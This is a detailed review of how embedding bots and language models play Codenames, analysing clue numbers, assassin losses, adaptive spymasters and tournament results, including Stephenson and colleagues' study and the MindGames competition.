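| Spymaster | Guesser | Average clue number | Average score | Average turns in games won | Assassin loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | GloVe | 1.72 | 5.24 | 5.24 | 0% |
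| Combined | Combined | 1.63 | 5.53 | 5.53 | 0% |
| Word2Vec | Word2Vec | 1.46 | 6.81 | 6.81 | 0% |
| GloVe | Combined | 1.71 | 5.42 | 5.42 | 0% |
| Combined | GloVe | 1.64 | 5.86 | 5.67 | 1% |
| Word2Vec | Combined | 1.48 | 10.64 | 7.90 | 16% |
| Combined | Word2Vec | 1.66 | 11.18 | 7.51 | 21% |
| GloVe | Word2Vec | 1.74 | 12.21 | 8.17 | 24% |
| Word2Vec | GloVe | 1.53 | 12.35 | 8.78 | 22% |

In 300 games of self-play, no guesser picked a wrong word of any kind. When Word2Vec and GloVe were paired with each other, the guesser hit the assassin in 22% of games with one as spymaster and 24% with the other. With 100 games per pair, the difference between those two rates could easily be chance, but the increase from zero in self-play is too large for chance to explain.

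When a Word2Vec spymaster is paired with a GloVe guesser instead of a Word2Vec one, its average score worsens by 5.5 turns, mostly because of the assassin. About 2 of these are extra turns in games that the team still won, and the other 3.5 come from the 25-point penalty for losing.

The average clue number hardly changes, though. Word2Vec averages 1.46 with its twin and 1.53 with GloVe, and GloVe goes from 1.72 to 1.74. Even this small difference may arise because wrong guesses lead to different positions. So for these bots the clue number is almost useless for judging how dangerous the clues are, since the same habits that are safe with one guesser are very dangerous with another.

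The figures also show that the bots don't avoid the assassin any more than other wrong words. In the four pairings where one player is Word2Vec and the other isn't, the guessers made about 1,190 wrong picks in 400 games, and 83 of those (7%) were the assassin. Random mistakes would give about the same result, because the assassin is one of 16 wrong words at the start (6.25%) and its share rises a little as other wrong words leave the board. A spymaster that kept its clues farther from the assassin than from the civilians should have brought the 7% down.

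In every pairing, the guessers picked exactly as many words as the clue number allowed unless they made a mistake first, so they never reduced the risk by stopping early. Unlike Stephenson and colleagues, Jaramillo and colleagues describe the original software as letting the guesser pass or take one extra guess, but this difference doesn't affect these results.

The Combined bot plays well with GloVe and badly with Word2Vec, although it contains both embeddings. A likely reason is that the cosine of two joined lists depends more on whichever list has the larger numbers, in this case probably GloVe's. In Stephenson and colleagues' games, the Combined bot won 79% with Word2Vec, while a similar bot in Kim and colleagues' earlier tournament won at least 90% with every embedding-based guesser. Stephenson and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7, the boldest of the three settings in that tournament,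 which may explain part of the difference. In both studies, the embedding-based guessers used word2vec, GloVe or both, the same methods that the bot combines.

Games are much harder to win with a guesser that doesn't use word embeddings. Kim and colleagues' spymasters won between 3.3% and 36.7% of their games with the WordNet guessers.

### Why the margin doesn't carry over

The spymaster's rule guarantees the order of the words only in its own embedding. A guesser with a different embedding may rank two words in the opposite order if their distances from the clue are similar. If CASTLE is 0.50 from "chess" in the guesser's embedding and BISHOP is 0.52, the guesser picks CASTLE before BISHOP, and the clue "chess 2" loses the game.

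How often this happens depends on how large the margin is relative to the usual disagreement between the embeddings. Suppose each of the guesser's distances differs from the spymaster's by a normally distributed amount, independent for each word, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The chance that CASTLE ends up closer to the clue than the farthest target is then as follows.

| Clue | Margin before CASTLE | Chance with the same embedding | Chance with the other embedding |
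|---|---|---|---|
| tournament 3 | 0.02 | 0% | 44% |
| chess 2 | 0.10 | 0% | 24% |
| pawn 2 | 0.22 | 0% | 6% |
| hour 1 | 0.62 | 0% | under 0.1% |

All four clues are equally safe in self-play, so self-play can't distinguish a spymaster that leaves a wide margin from one that leaves almost none. With any other guesser, the margin determines what happens. To choose sensibly between these clues, the spymaster needs to estimate how much the guesser will disagree with it. Kim and colleagues' bots have no such estimate because they model the guesser as a copy of themselves. Some later bots adapt to a partner during play.

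The search for the best clue adds to this problem. The program picks the clue with the most favourable distances from thousands of candidates, so it tends to find words that its embedding wrongly places close to the targets. In an example from Koyyalagunta and colleagues, a word2vec spymaster chose "duke" as a clue for SLUG. A word2vec guesser picks SLUG because it has the same association, but a person would probably miss it. They conclude that games between bots measure how well two embeddings agree, not how good the clues are.

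Jaramillo and colleagues tested a risk setting in both kinds of game. They started with bots that ignored the wrong words, then added their graded penalties for civilians, opponents' words and the assassin. To apply the penalties, they first tried pushing the average position of the targets away from the wrong words and looking for a clue nearby, but the point moved so far that the words around it were no longer related to the targets. They instead collected words near the targets and then used the penalties to rank them.

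In self-play, the penalties raised the win rate of their bot based on GPT-2 from 63% to 90%. It still fell short of the 100% that the combined word2vec and GloVe bot achieved with itself, probably because a penalty only makes a dangerous clue less attractive, whereas Kim and colleagues' rule forbids it. With the combined bot as guesser, the GPT-2 spymaster won 60% of its games without the penalties and 57% with them. With GPT-2 as guesser and a spymaster that drew its clues from Wikipedia summaries and dictionary definitions, the win rate fell from 33% to 23% when the penalties were added. Each pair played only 30 games, so these drops are one game and three games and may well be chance, but neither pairing showed the large gain seen in self-play. The penalties did have some benefit with other partners, because they reduced the number of wrong words that guessers picked in all the pairings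 of the first tournament.

The pairing that won 57% of its games averaged 7.6 turns in its wins, compared with 7.93 for the combined bot paired with itself. That average makes the pairing look faster than it was because it leaves out the losses. If we count each loss as 25 turns, its average is about 15.

### Why self-play rewards boldness

Kim and colleagues' spymasters won every game with their twins, and higher thresholds only reduced the number of turns. A designer who used self-play to find the best threshold would therefore always choose a high one. Across the whole tournament, however, the win rate fell as the threshold rose. The best threshold depends on the partner, and self-play finds it only for a twin, with which caution has no benefit.

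The two-team version doesn't remove this problem if the spymaster and guesser on each team still use the same embedding. In Stephenson and colleagues' games, the GloVe team beat the Word2Vec team 79 to 21 when it went first and 72 to 28 when it went second, and neither team hit the assassin. If neither side makes mistakes, the team that covers its words in fewer clues wins. GloVe covered more words per clue, but this may partly reflect the settings, since Stephenson and colleagues list a threshold of 0.7 for Word2Vec and none for GloVe. A spymaster could win this tournament by always giving a clue for as many words as its embedding allows, regardless of the score or how close the assassin is to the clue.

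## Simulations in which the guesser is unknown

A spymaster with a new partner has to choose a clue before it knows how risky the clue is. Kim and colleagues' spymasters treat every partner as a copy of themselves and don't learn from mistakes. Archibald and Brosnahan point out that such a spymaster may repeat a clue on the turn after it led to a wrong pick, because the clue still ranks highest by the spymaster's own measure.

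Researchers at Brigham Young University have since written spymasters that learn from the guesser's picks or allow for error in them.

### Switching between spymasters

Archibald and Brosnahan's Adaptive Codenames Ensemble (ACE) contains several complete spymasters, called experts. On each turn, it gives one expert's clue and records the guesser's response. The experts differ only in their embeddings: word2vec, four sizes of GloVe, a combination of word2vec and GloVe, and ConceptNet Numberbatch, which combines information learned from text with a database of common-sense relations. All of them play boldly because they follow the usual rule of covering as many targets as possible, with no distance threshold or cap on the clue number.

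To choose an expert, ACE uses a standard rule for gambling on slot machines with unknown payouts. Each expert i gets the score

score(i) = r + c × √(log N / n)

where r is the average rating of the turns on which ACE used that expert, n is the number of those turns, N is the number of turns so far with all experts, and c is 0.5. The expert with the highest score gives the next clue. Suppose that one expert has averaged 1.0 over 20 turns and another 0.6 over two. Their scores are 1.20 and 1.22, so ACE gives the second expert another try, since two turns are weak evidence against it.

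This rule favours experts that ACE has little data on, which is almost the opposite of caution. ACE also tries every expert once before comparing them. There are seven experts and most games last four to six turns, so the first game usually ends before ACE has tried them all. That hardly matters over 50 games with the same partner, but someone who plays only once gets a nearly random choice of spymaster.

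### Rating a single turn

ACE needs a rating after every turn, but win rates and average turn counts are available only after whole games. Archibald and Brosnahan therefore devised the Codenames Linear Team (CoLT) rating. It assigns a weight to each of the 36 possible outcomes of a turn, and a team's rating is the average weight of its turns. If one team's rating exceeds another's by d, its predicted chance of beating the other in a two-team game is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), as with chess ratings.

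To find the weights, they invented teams by drawing random frequencies for the 36 outcomes, simulated 1,000 games for each match-up, and fitted the weights to the results of 18,000 match-ups. On match-ups that they had held back, the ratings explained about 88% of the variation in the simulated win rates. These are the weights for turns with up to three correct picks:

| How the turn ended | No correct picks | One | Two | Three |
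|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wrong pick | – | 1.71 | 1.94 | 2.27 |
| Civilian | −1.85 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 1.47 |
| Opponent's word | −4.70 | −1.64 | −0.40 | 0.49 |
| Assassin | −9.74 | −5.55 | −4.57 | −3.80 |

The order within each column is sensible, and the assassin is by far the worst outcome, but some weights are odd. Finding two words and then a civilian rates 1.1 points lower than finding two and stopping, although the team has found two words either way. Finding all nine words in one turn, which wins the game, rates only 1.53, less than finding one word. Archibald and Brosnahan attribute this low rating to such turns being rare in the data, and they expect the weights to change with other training data.

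CoLT is therefore a poor guide to how many words a clue should cover. Suppose a team has found two words and has a 60% chance of finding a third and a 40% chance of hitting a civilian. In the real game the team loses nothing by guessing again, but by these weights the third guess lowers the average from 1.94 to 1.70. The weights also stay the same whether the opponents need one word or eight. ACE uses the weights only to compare experts with one another, so these faults probably matter less there.

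If an expert's first clue leads straight to the assassin, its average score is −9.74. After 250 turns, its bonus for inexperience has grown to only about 1.2, so ACE would practically never use that expert again with this partner, even if it were the best available and had merely been unlucky.

### What the ensemble gained

Archibald and Brosnahan tested ACE in the single-team version with a guesser for each of the seven embeddings. They repeated each 50-game partnership about 580 times. In one condition, the ensemble included an expert with the guesser's own embedding (for the combined bot, only a similar one). In the other, they removed the exact match.

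| Spymaster | Win rate with a match | Turns in games won | Win rate without a match | Turns in games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 99% | 4.03 | 88% | 5.15 |
| Best all-round expert | 87% | 5.28 | 85% | 5.48 |
| Random expert each turn | 85% | 5.34 | 82% | 5.70 |
| Best expert for each guesser, known in advance | 100% | 3.95 | 90% | 4.88 |

When a match is available, ACE does almost as well as a spymaster that knows its partner from the start. Its CoLT rating is 1.94, against 0.84 for the best all-round expert, which implies that ACE would win about 75% of two-team games between them. Without a match, the ratings are 0.86 and 0.63, which implies that ACE would win about 56%.

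When there is a match, ACE finds it quickly. Its average rating is 1.94 over all games, 1.99 without the first two, and 2.02 over the last ten. When there is no match, ACE improves more slowly, averaging 0.86 over all games and 0.93 over the last ten.

However, ACE never becomes more cautious. It can make play safer only by switching to an expert whose clues work better with the guesser, and sometimes there isn't one. With the word2vec guesser and no word2vec expert, the best available expert won 78% of its games and ACE won 76%. A spymaster that switched to clues for one word after repeated failures might well have lost fewer games, but none of the experts plays that way.

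### Treating the guesser as a noisy copy

A spymaster can also allow for an unfamiliar guesser by assuming that it associates words as the spymaster does, apart from random errors, and looking for a clue that would still work despite them. Archibald and Blaylock took this approach in *Noisy Communication Modeling for Improved Cooperation in Codenames* (2024). Stephenson and colleagues describe Archibald and Blaylock's program as deliberately adding noise to a clue so that it works with more teammates. According to Bills and colleagues, the program learns how much noise suits its partner but doesn't change its underlying model of that partner.

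A small example shows why noise should make a spymaster aim at fewer words. On the board with KNIGHT, BISHOP, CLOCK and the assassin CASTLE, the invented margins before CASTLE were 0.02 for "tournament 3", 0.22 for "pawn 2" and 0.62 for "hour 1". Suppose the guesser's distances vary randomly around the spymaster's, as before, and the guesser's only possible mistake is picking CASTLE instead of the last target. Under Bills and colleagues' scoring, a correct pick earns 1 point and picking the assassin loses 9. The penalty for using a turn is the same for every clue, so it doesn't affect the comparison. A clue for n words is then worth n − 10p points, where p is the chance of the mistake.

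| Standard deviation of the noise | tournament 3 | pawn 2 | hour 1 | Best clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | tournament 3 |
| 0.1 | −1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 | pawn 2 |
| 0.2 | −1.7 | −0.2 | 0.9 | hour 1 |

The spymaster weighs losing the same way in every row. It aims at fewer words with noisier guessers because a clue that has to fit more words usually leaves a smaller gap before the assassin, and a noisy guesser is more likely to pick the assassin when the gap is small. If the spymaster could find a clue for three words with a gap of 0.6, it should give that clue even to a very noisy guesser.

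The noise also stands in for systematic errors. A guesser whose embedding puts CASTLE too close to "chess" will make the same mistake every time. A spymaster that learns only a noise level will treat this partner as unreliable and give smaller clues on every subject. It would do better to learn the partner's associations, so that it can avoid chess clues when CASTLE is on the board and still give larger clues on other subjects.

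### Working out who the guesser is

Bills and colleagues' spymaster tries to learn exactly that. It starts with four models of the guesser, one each for word2vec, GloVe, ConceptNet Numberbatch and Dict2Vec, and gives each a probability of 25%. After the guesser's picks, it updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

P(model | picks) ∝ P(picks | model) × P(model)

The spymaster estimates how likely a model was to make those picks by simulating the model's response ten times, each time shifting the clue's position in the embedding at random. It counts how often the simulated picks match the real ones and adds one, so that no model's probability falls to zero. If the four models match 7, 1, 0 and 0 times, the counts become 8, 2, 1 and 1, and the probabilities become 67%, 17%, 8% and 8%.

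The spymaster then averages the score of each possible clue over the four models, weighted by their probabilities. For example, suppose "hour 1" works with all four, while "pawn 2" works with the first three but would lead the fourth to pick KNIGHT and then CASTLE. With equal probabilities, "pawn 2" is worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 8 = −0.5 points, so the spymaster gives "hour 1", which is worth 1. If it already made the update above on an earlier turn, the fourth model's probability is down to 8% and "pawn 2" is worth about 1.2, so the spymaster gives that bolder clue instead. The spymaster needs no separate rule to be careful with unfamiliar guessers, because its caution comes from the differences between its models and disappears as the fourth becomes unlikely.

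Bills and colleagues also consider how far each player reasons about the other. Their framework builds on an earlier hierarchy by Bills and Archibald. A level-0 guesser picks the words nearest to the clue, and a level-0 spymaster gives the best clue for that guesser. A level-1 guesser assumes a level-0 spymaster and works out which arrangements of the board would have led that spymaster to give the clues so far. A level-1 spymaster plans for that guesser, and so on. In a cognitive hierarchy, a player assigns probabilities to several kinds of lower-level partner instead of assuming one.

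This kind of reasoning can mislead a guesser when the spymaster is being careful. If the guesser believes that its spymaster always covers as many words as possible, then "hour 1" suggests that KNIGHT and BISHOP are not both red, because otherwise the spymaster would have said "pawn 2". On this board both are red, so if the spymaster was being careful, the guesser may later skip the words it needs. Bills and colleagues warn that players in the earlier hierarchy do badly when their assumptions about a teammate are wrong. They tested their own players only at level 1.

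### When allowing for noise pays

Bills and colleagues compared two versions of their spymaster. Both learn which model fits the guesser, but only one also assumes that the guesser reads clues with some noise. They played 500 single-team games with each guesser. Four of the guessers used embeddings from the spymaster's models, and four used other embeddings: a smaller GloVe, a combination of word2vec and GloVe, FastText (which builds words from groups of letters), and ELMo (from a neural network that reads words in context). In a second set of games, the experimenters randomly disturbed every clue before the guesser read it.

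| Spymaster | Familiar guessers | Unfamiliar guessers | Familiar, disturbed clues | Unfamiliar, disturbed clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed bot for each guesser | 92.6% | 71.8% | 37.0% | 46.8% |
| Learns, assumes no noise | 96.0% | 76.1% | 37.0% | 47.7% |
| Learns, assumes noise | 86.0% | 87.2% | 45.0% | 62.5% |

The first row is a demanding comparison because it uses whichever of the four fixed spymasters did best with each guesser. No single one of the four reaches the averages in that row.

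When the spymaster assumes noise, its win rate falls by ten percentage points with familiar guessers that receive its clues intact, and rises by eleven with unfamiliar ones. The drop is clearest with the word2vec guesser, where the spymaster won every game when it assumed no noise and 83% of games when it assumed noise. This is probably because a spymaster that assumes noise can't tell which clues are certain to work with that guesser, so it passes up some of them for clues that only work on average.

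A better spymaster would assume a lot of noise at first and less as its predictions came true. Neither program quite does this. Archibald and Blaylock's program learns the noise level but uses only one model of the guesser. Bills and colleagues' program learns which model fits the guesser, but it keeps the noise level fixed even when it is almost certain who its partner is.

Bills and colleagues report only win rates, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from aiming at fewer words. The spymaster could have kept the same clue numbers and found clue words with wider gaps, or given many more clues for one word. In the second case, it would have won more single-team games but might have been too slow for a race against another team.

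The learning spymaster's advantage also comes partly from judging harm better. With the Dict2Vec guesser, it won 86% of its games without assuming noise, while the best fixed bot won 70%. Bills and colleagues suggest that when every available clue is bad, their spymaster, unlike the fixed bots, can choose one that is likely to lead to a less harmful mistake than guessing the assassin.

Adapting was much harder for guessers. The best of Bills and colleagues' learning guessers won 53% of its games with unfamiliar spymasters whose clues arrived intact, compared with 71% for the best fixed guessers. A clue reflects both the board and the spymaster's habits, so a guesser has less evidence for identifying its partner.

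### How strange the partners were

Some of the "unfamiliar" guessers were closely related to models the spymaster already had. The noise-assuming spymaster won 97% of its games with the smaller GloVe and 99% with the combination of word2vec and GloVe, but only 80% with FastText and 72% with ELMo. Four of the seven guessers in Archibald and Brosnahan's experiments were likewise versions of GloVe, which generally play well together. The averages therefore probably overstate how well these methods work with a guesser unlike any model the spymaster has.

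More importantly, every partner in the main comparisons was an embedding bot, which guesses the same way in every game. Archibald and Brosnahan think ACE adapts fast enough to be useful with people, and Bills and colleagues say they would like to test their players with people, but neither study included human players. A human guesser may stop early, go back to a word from an earlier clue, or start reading clues differently after noticing how the spymaster plays. A spymaster built on these models would have to treat all of this behavior as noise, and might stay cautious with a partner who was becoming easier to play with.

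## Tournaments between language models

A language model has no risk threshold or penalty to look up, so evidence about its risk-taking must come from games. Stephenson and colleagues report the most detailed results, from tests of language models on both versions of Codenames. A 2025 competition added several thousand games, though its organisers were not measuring risk-taking.

### Nine models with short prompts

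Stephenson and colleagues started with 15 models and dropped six, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku, because these broke the rules or the answer format so often that their play was close to random. Four of the remaining nine played the single-team version in all 16 combinations of spymaster and guesser: GPT-4o from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and Llama 3.1 (70B) from Meta. The other five (OpenAI's o1-preview, o1-mini and o3-mini, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3) played only with copies of themselves because of high prices or usage limits. The 100 games with o1-preview alone cost $288.

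Every pairing played the same 100 boards. All nine models date from 2024 or January 2025, and their makers have since replaced them several times.

Four of the nine (o1-preview, o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1) are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The other five had to give a clue almost immediately, because the prompt asked for a word and a number in a fixed format and "no additional text".

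As Stephenson and colleagues describe it, the prompt also did not mention that a loss in the single-team version counts as 25 turns, so a model could hardly adjust its clues to that penalty. The prompt did give the rules of the full game, including that picking the assassin loses.

### Clue numbers and losses

The table shows the nine models in self-play, ordered from the lowest clue number to the highest. Words found per turn is nine (the number of words a team needs to find) divided by the average length, in turns, of the games it won. Wrong picks include civilians, opposing words and the assassin.

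| Model | Average clue number | Picks per turn | Words found per turn in games won | Wrong picks per game | Assassin loss rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.01 | 2.49 | 8% | 10.18 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 1.45 | 1.15 | 2.37 | 16% | 10.58 |
| Gemini-1.5 | 1.63 | 1.46 | 1.13 | 2.51 | 14% | 10.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.77 | 1.50 | 1.15 | 2.82 | 16% | 10.59 |
| o1-preview | 1.95 | 1.88 | 1.52 | 2.17 | 13% | 8.41 |
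| Sonnet-3.5 | 2.02 | 1.84 | 1.27 | 4.00 | 22% | 11.01 |
| o1-mini | 2.09 | 1.91 | 1.34 | 3.78 | 24% | 11.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.95 | 1.97 | 1.35 | 4.05 | 25% | 11.24 |
| o3-mini | 3.40 | 2.04 | 1.47 | 3.57 | 19% | 9.70 |

Stephenson and colleagues measure risk by the average clue number, and some evidence suggests that this number tracks danger. Across all 21 pairings of language models, the rank correlation between the clue number and the assassin loss rate is 0.821, where 1 would mean that the two put the pairings in exactly the same order. That figure counts four of the spymasters four times each, once for each guesser. Across the nine self-play pairs alone, the correlation is about 0.77.

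The four spymasters that played with every guesser provide the best evidence because each played 400 games. Llama's teams lost 11% of their games to the assassin, GPT-4o's 14.5%, Gemini's 17% and Sonnet's 23%. Among these four, the higher a spymaster's clue numbers, the more often its team lost to the assassin.

### Aiming at more words and finding them

The clue number can overstate how many targets the guesser can find, by a wide margin for some models. On average, o3-mini announced 3.40 words per clue and its guesser made 2.04 picks, but the team found only 1.47 words per turn in the games it won. o1-preview announced far fewer words (1.95) and found slightly more (1.52).

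o3-mini's high clue numbers were risky because the guesser, which can always stop early, did so on only 17% of turns. The pair made 3.57 wrong picks per game in games that lasted about six turns, so more than half of its turns ended with a mistake.

The comparison between o1-preview and Sonnet is more informative, because both aimed at about two words per clue. o1-preview lost 13% of its games to the assassin and Sonnet lost 22%. With 100 games each, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Wrong picks of all kinds are far more common than assassin picks, so they allow a more reliable comparison. o1-preview's guesser made 217 in 100 games and Sonnet's made 400, a difference much too large to be luck.

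These counts also give a rough error rate per pick. In a won game the guesser finds all nine words. If we assume that it had found about half of them when a lost game ended, roughly one pick in five was wrong for o1-preview and one in three for Sonnet. Other assumptions about the lost games barely change these rates. For Llama, which mostly gave clues for one word, the rate was also a little over one in five. o1-preview's guesser was therefore about as reliable with clues for two words as Llama's was with clues for one, and o1-preview needed three fewer turns to win, even though it was much the riskier spymaster when judged by clue number alone.

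o1-preview played only with itself, so it isn't clear why it did well. Its spymaster may have given better clues, its guesser may have interpreted them better, or the two copies may have made the same associations. Shared associations explained the embedding bots' perfect records in self-play, but they are a less likely explanation here because the four models that played in every combination did only slightly better when paired with a copy of themselves. In self-play, they lost 15% of their games to the assassin and had an average score of 10.5, compared with 17% and 10.9 in cross-play.

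So unlike an embedding bot's clue, a language model's clue is about as risky when a copy of the model is guessing as when a different model is. The copy has the same training but isn't told which words the clue was meant for, and evidently it often fails to guess them.

The four reasoning models were the four fastest in the games they won. They also had four of the five highest clue numbers, so working through the problem first didn't make them more cautious. o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had about a 25% chance of losing to the assassin. Only o1-preview was fast and made few wrong picks.

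### Do the models steer away from the assassin?

In cross-play between embedding bots, wrong guesses hit the assassin about as often as random mistakes would. The language models' wrong guesses hit it slightly less often.

In the 2,100 single-team games between language models, the guessers made about 6,290 wrong picks, and 357 of these (5.7%) were the assassin. Random mistakes would give around 7%. The spymasters therefore steered guessers away from the assassin only slightly, with perhaps a fifth fewer assassin picks than chance would produce. Some of this effect may come from the boards, since every pairing played the same 100 and a few may have had an assassin that was easy to avoid.

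In Llama's self-play games, only 8 of 249 wrong picks (3%) were the assassin. This may be luck, because the share was 5.5%, close to the general average, when other models guessed from Llama's clues. Llama's low loss rate comes mostly from having fewer wrong picks per game than the bolder spymasters.

The models made almost no distinction between opposing words and civilians either. Opposing words made up 51% of the wrong picks that weren't the assassin, compared with 53% expected by chance. o1-preview was an exception. Its guesser picked 84 opposing words and 120 civilians, compared with about 109 and 95 expected by chance. This did not help o1-preview in the single-team version, but it would have helped in a race against another team.

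### How the guesser changes the danger

Sonnet's average clue number was between 1.99 and 2.04 with all four guessers, but its results differed considerably between them.

| Guesser with Sonnet as spymaster | Turns on which the guesser stopped early | Assassin loss rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.7% | 30% | 12.34 |
| Sonnet-3.5 | 6.9% | 22% | 11.01 |
| Llama-3.1 | 21.3% | 21% | 11.31 |
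| Gemini-1.5 | 18.1% | 18% | 10.55 |

The difference between 30% and 18% is at the edge of what chance could produce in 100 games each, but it fits how the two guessers played. GPT-4o almost always made as many picks as the clue number allowed, so with Sonnet's clues it went on to guess the words with the weakest connection, while Gemini often stopped sooner. A spymaster that accounted for its partner's habits could give Gemini a "3" as an upper limit, but would have to plan for GPT-4o probably making all three guesses.

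How often a guesser stops early is a poor measure of its caution, because it also depends on the spymaster's clues. Stephenson and colleagues observe that guessers stopped early much more often with risky spymasters than with cautious ones. Part of this follows from the rules, because a guesser can't stop early on a clue for one word, and most of Llama's clues were for one word. Gemini stopped early on 18.1% of turns with Sonnet and 0.8% with Llama, mainly because it had more chances to stop with Sonnet, so the difference doesn't show that it judged Sonnet's clues less trustworthy.

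Guessers can also add risk that the spymaster did not intend. o1-preview's guesser went one pick beyond the clue number on 14% of its turns, and o1-mini's did so on 16%. According to Stephenson and colleagues, these two models mostly made the extra pick because another word seemed to fit the current clue. A wrong extra pick counts as the pair's mistake even if the spymaster gave a good clue with the right number, which makes o1-preview's low error rate more impressive.

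### Why the clue number falls during a game

Stephenson and colleagues also found that the clue number fell as the game went on for all four models that played in every combination. Gemini and Sonnet both opened with an average clue number of 2.72. Gemini's and Llama's numbers then dropped sharply over the next turns, while Sonnet's and GPT-4o's fell gradually.

Gemini and Sonnet took the same risk on the first turn, and all of the difference between them arose later, which the overall averages don't show. If Gemini's games lasted seven or eight turns, its clues after the first must have targeted about 1.5 words on average, while Sonnet's targeted about 1.9.

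Even a spymaster that never considered risk would produce this fall, so it doesn't by itself show growing caution. A team with two words left can't sensibly give a clue for three. The spymaster also tends to use the best groups first, which leaves words with little in common. Finally, the later averages come only from games that were still going, which are disproportionately those in which earlier clues had failed.

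The fall also can't be a response to the score, because the single-team version has no opponents. To find out whether a model adjusts its risk to the score, a researcher would have to compare turns on which its team has the same number of words left but the opponents have different numbers left. Stephenson and colleagues don't make that comparison, and they don't report clue numbers for their two-team games.

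### How the 25-point penalty sets the ranking

The average score in the single-team version combines two quantities, how fast a team wins and how often it loses. For Sonnet in self-play, the calculation is

0.78 × 7.06 + 0.22 × 25 = 5.51 + 5.50 = 11.01

so half of its score comes from the 22 games that it lost. The same breakdown for some of the other models shows how much the penalty matters.

| Model | Average turns in games won | Part of the score from wins | Part of the score from losses | Average score |
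|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 8.89 | 8.18 | 2.00 | 10.18 |
| GPT-4o | 7.83 | 6.58 | 4.00 | 10.58 |
| Sonnet-3.5 | 7.06 | 5.51 | 5.50 | 11.01 |
| o3-mini | 6.11 | 4.95 | 4.75 | 9.70 |
| o1-preview | 5.93 | 5.16 | 3.25 | 8.41 |

In the games they won, Llama's teams took almost nine turns to find nine words, or about one clue per word. Sonnet's teams won nearly two turns faster but had a worse average because each loss counted as 25 turns. If a loss counted as 19 turns, the two models would tie, and with any smaller penalty Sonnet would be ahead. The rules of Codenames don't assign a number of turns to a loss, so the ranking of these two models depends on a choice by the people who designed the scoring.

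Reporting the scores to two decimal places also overstates their precision, because a few losses change the average a lot. Sonnet's average has a standard error of about 0.8 turns and Llama's about 0.5, so the gap of 0.8 between them could easily be due to chance, as could o1-preview's lead of 1.3 over o3-mini. o1-preview's lead of 1.8 over Llama is probably real.

o1-preview and o3-mini both beat Llama's score with far higher clue numbers. A cautious style therefore isn't necessary for a good score even under a rule that punishes losses heavily. What the rule does punish is giving clues for two words that the guesser can't follow, as Sonnet often did.

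### Does boldness win races?

In the two-team version, Stephenson and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini, Sonnet and Llama play one another and themselves. Each team used one model as both spymaster and guesser. The models played 100 games in each of 16 match-ups, and nearly a third of the 1,600 games ended because a team picked the assassin.

Stephenson and colleagues report that Sonnet was the worst of these four models in the single-team version but the best in this one, and they conclude that playing slightly riskier than the opponent seems to be a smart strategy. The earlier break-even calculations are consistent with this conclusion, because the acceptable risk is higher in a level race than under the 25-point rule.

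The figures from Stephenson and colleagues don't support the claim about Sonnet. Sonnet had the best win rate among teams that went first, 56.75% compared with 51% for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o had the best rate among teams that went second, 58.75% compared with 50.25% for Sonnet. Averaged over going first and going second, GPT-4o won 54.9% and Sonnet 53.5%. The copy of the paper in the repository of UCLouvain, a Belgian university, has the same figures and conclusion.

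Those averages include games in which a model played itself, which always give it one win and one loss. Without them, each model has 600 games against the other three. The last column of the table covers only the games in which neither team picked the assassin, so it shows how well each model did in the race to find all its words.

| Model | Clue number in single-team self-play | Games won | Games lost to the assassin | Games won when nobody picked the assassin |
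|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet-3.5 | 2.02 | 54.7% | 19.0% | 60% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 1.63 | 41.8% | 14.5% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 56.5% | 15.7% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1 | 1.30 | 47.0% | 11.5% | 42% |

Bolder models, those that gave higher clue numbers, did not win more often overall. The bolder model came out ahead in three of the six pairings between different models and won 600 of the 1,200 games. The second boldest model had the lowest win rate, and the second most cautious had the highest.

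Sonnet's results against Llama, the most cautious model, are the best evidence for the claim. Sonnet won 117 of their 200 games, which would be unlikely if the teams were equally good. Llama seems to have been too slow, since it picked the assassin less often than any other model but lost most of the games that came down to a race. However, Sonnet won 98 of its 200 games against GPT-4o. A match-up of 100 games has a standard error of about five percentage points, so these results don't show whether GPT-4o or Sonnet was better. They do show that Gemini was weaker than both, although its clue number lies between theirs.

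Sonnet didn't beat GPT-4o in the race, even though its single-team wins were 0.8 turns faster, probably because its guesser uncovers more opposing words. In the single-team games, Sonnet's guesser uncovered about two of them per game and GPT-4o's about one. In a race, each of these words saves the opponents most of a turn, because these teams found only a little over one word per turn. Sonnet's mistakes therefore probably roughly cancelled out the time its larger clues had saved. This doesn't explain why Gemini did so badly, since it was faster than Llama in the single-team games and uncovered about as many opposing words.

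The models' assassin loss rates were similar in the two versions. Stephenson and colleagues take this as a sign that the models hardly changed their strategy, which would be unsurprising because the prompt described the full game in both cases. But a two-team game can end when the other side finishes first, leaving a team fewer turns in which to hit the assassin. The same loss rate per game could therefore mean a slightly higher risk per turn in the two-team version.

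The win and loss rates from these games do not settle the main question about calibration, because they are measured over whole games. A team could win more races by taking more risk on every turn or only when behind, and both strategies could produce the same rates.

### The MindGames competition

The *MINDGAMES* arena collected many more games. It ran as a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, and 76 teams entered 944 programs, called agents, across four games. One division allowed only open models with fewer than nine billion parameters, and the other had no size limit. The organisers ran an open ladder from July to October, with 5,603 games of Codenames, and then a final stage with 879.

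In Codenames, each agent takes one of the four seats, so its partner is usually a program written by someone else. The prompt covers the race between the teams, the assassin and the extra guess. This setup would suit a study of risk very well, because every team is in a race and many teams pair agents that weren't designed to play together.

Most games in the first stage never got that far, because an illegal clue, such as one that contains a word on the board, loses the game immediately. On the ladder, 82% of games ended this way, and another 4% reached the turn limit. In the final stage, illegal clues still ended 339 of 879 games (39%). Teams therefore lost about one game in five this way, more than the 15% that teams lost to the assassin in the two-team games of Stephenson and colleagues. In those games, the software asked the model for another clue if the first was illegal.

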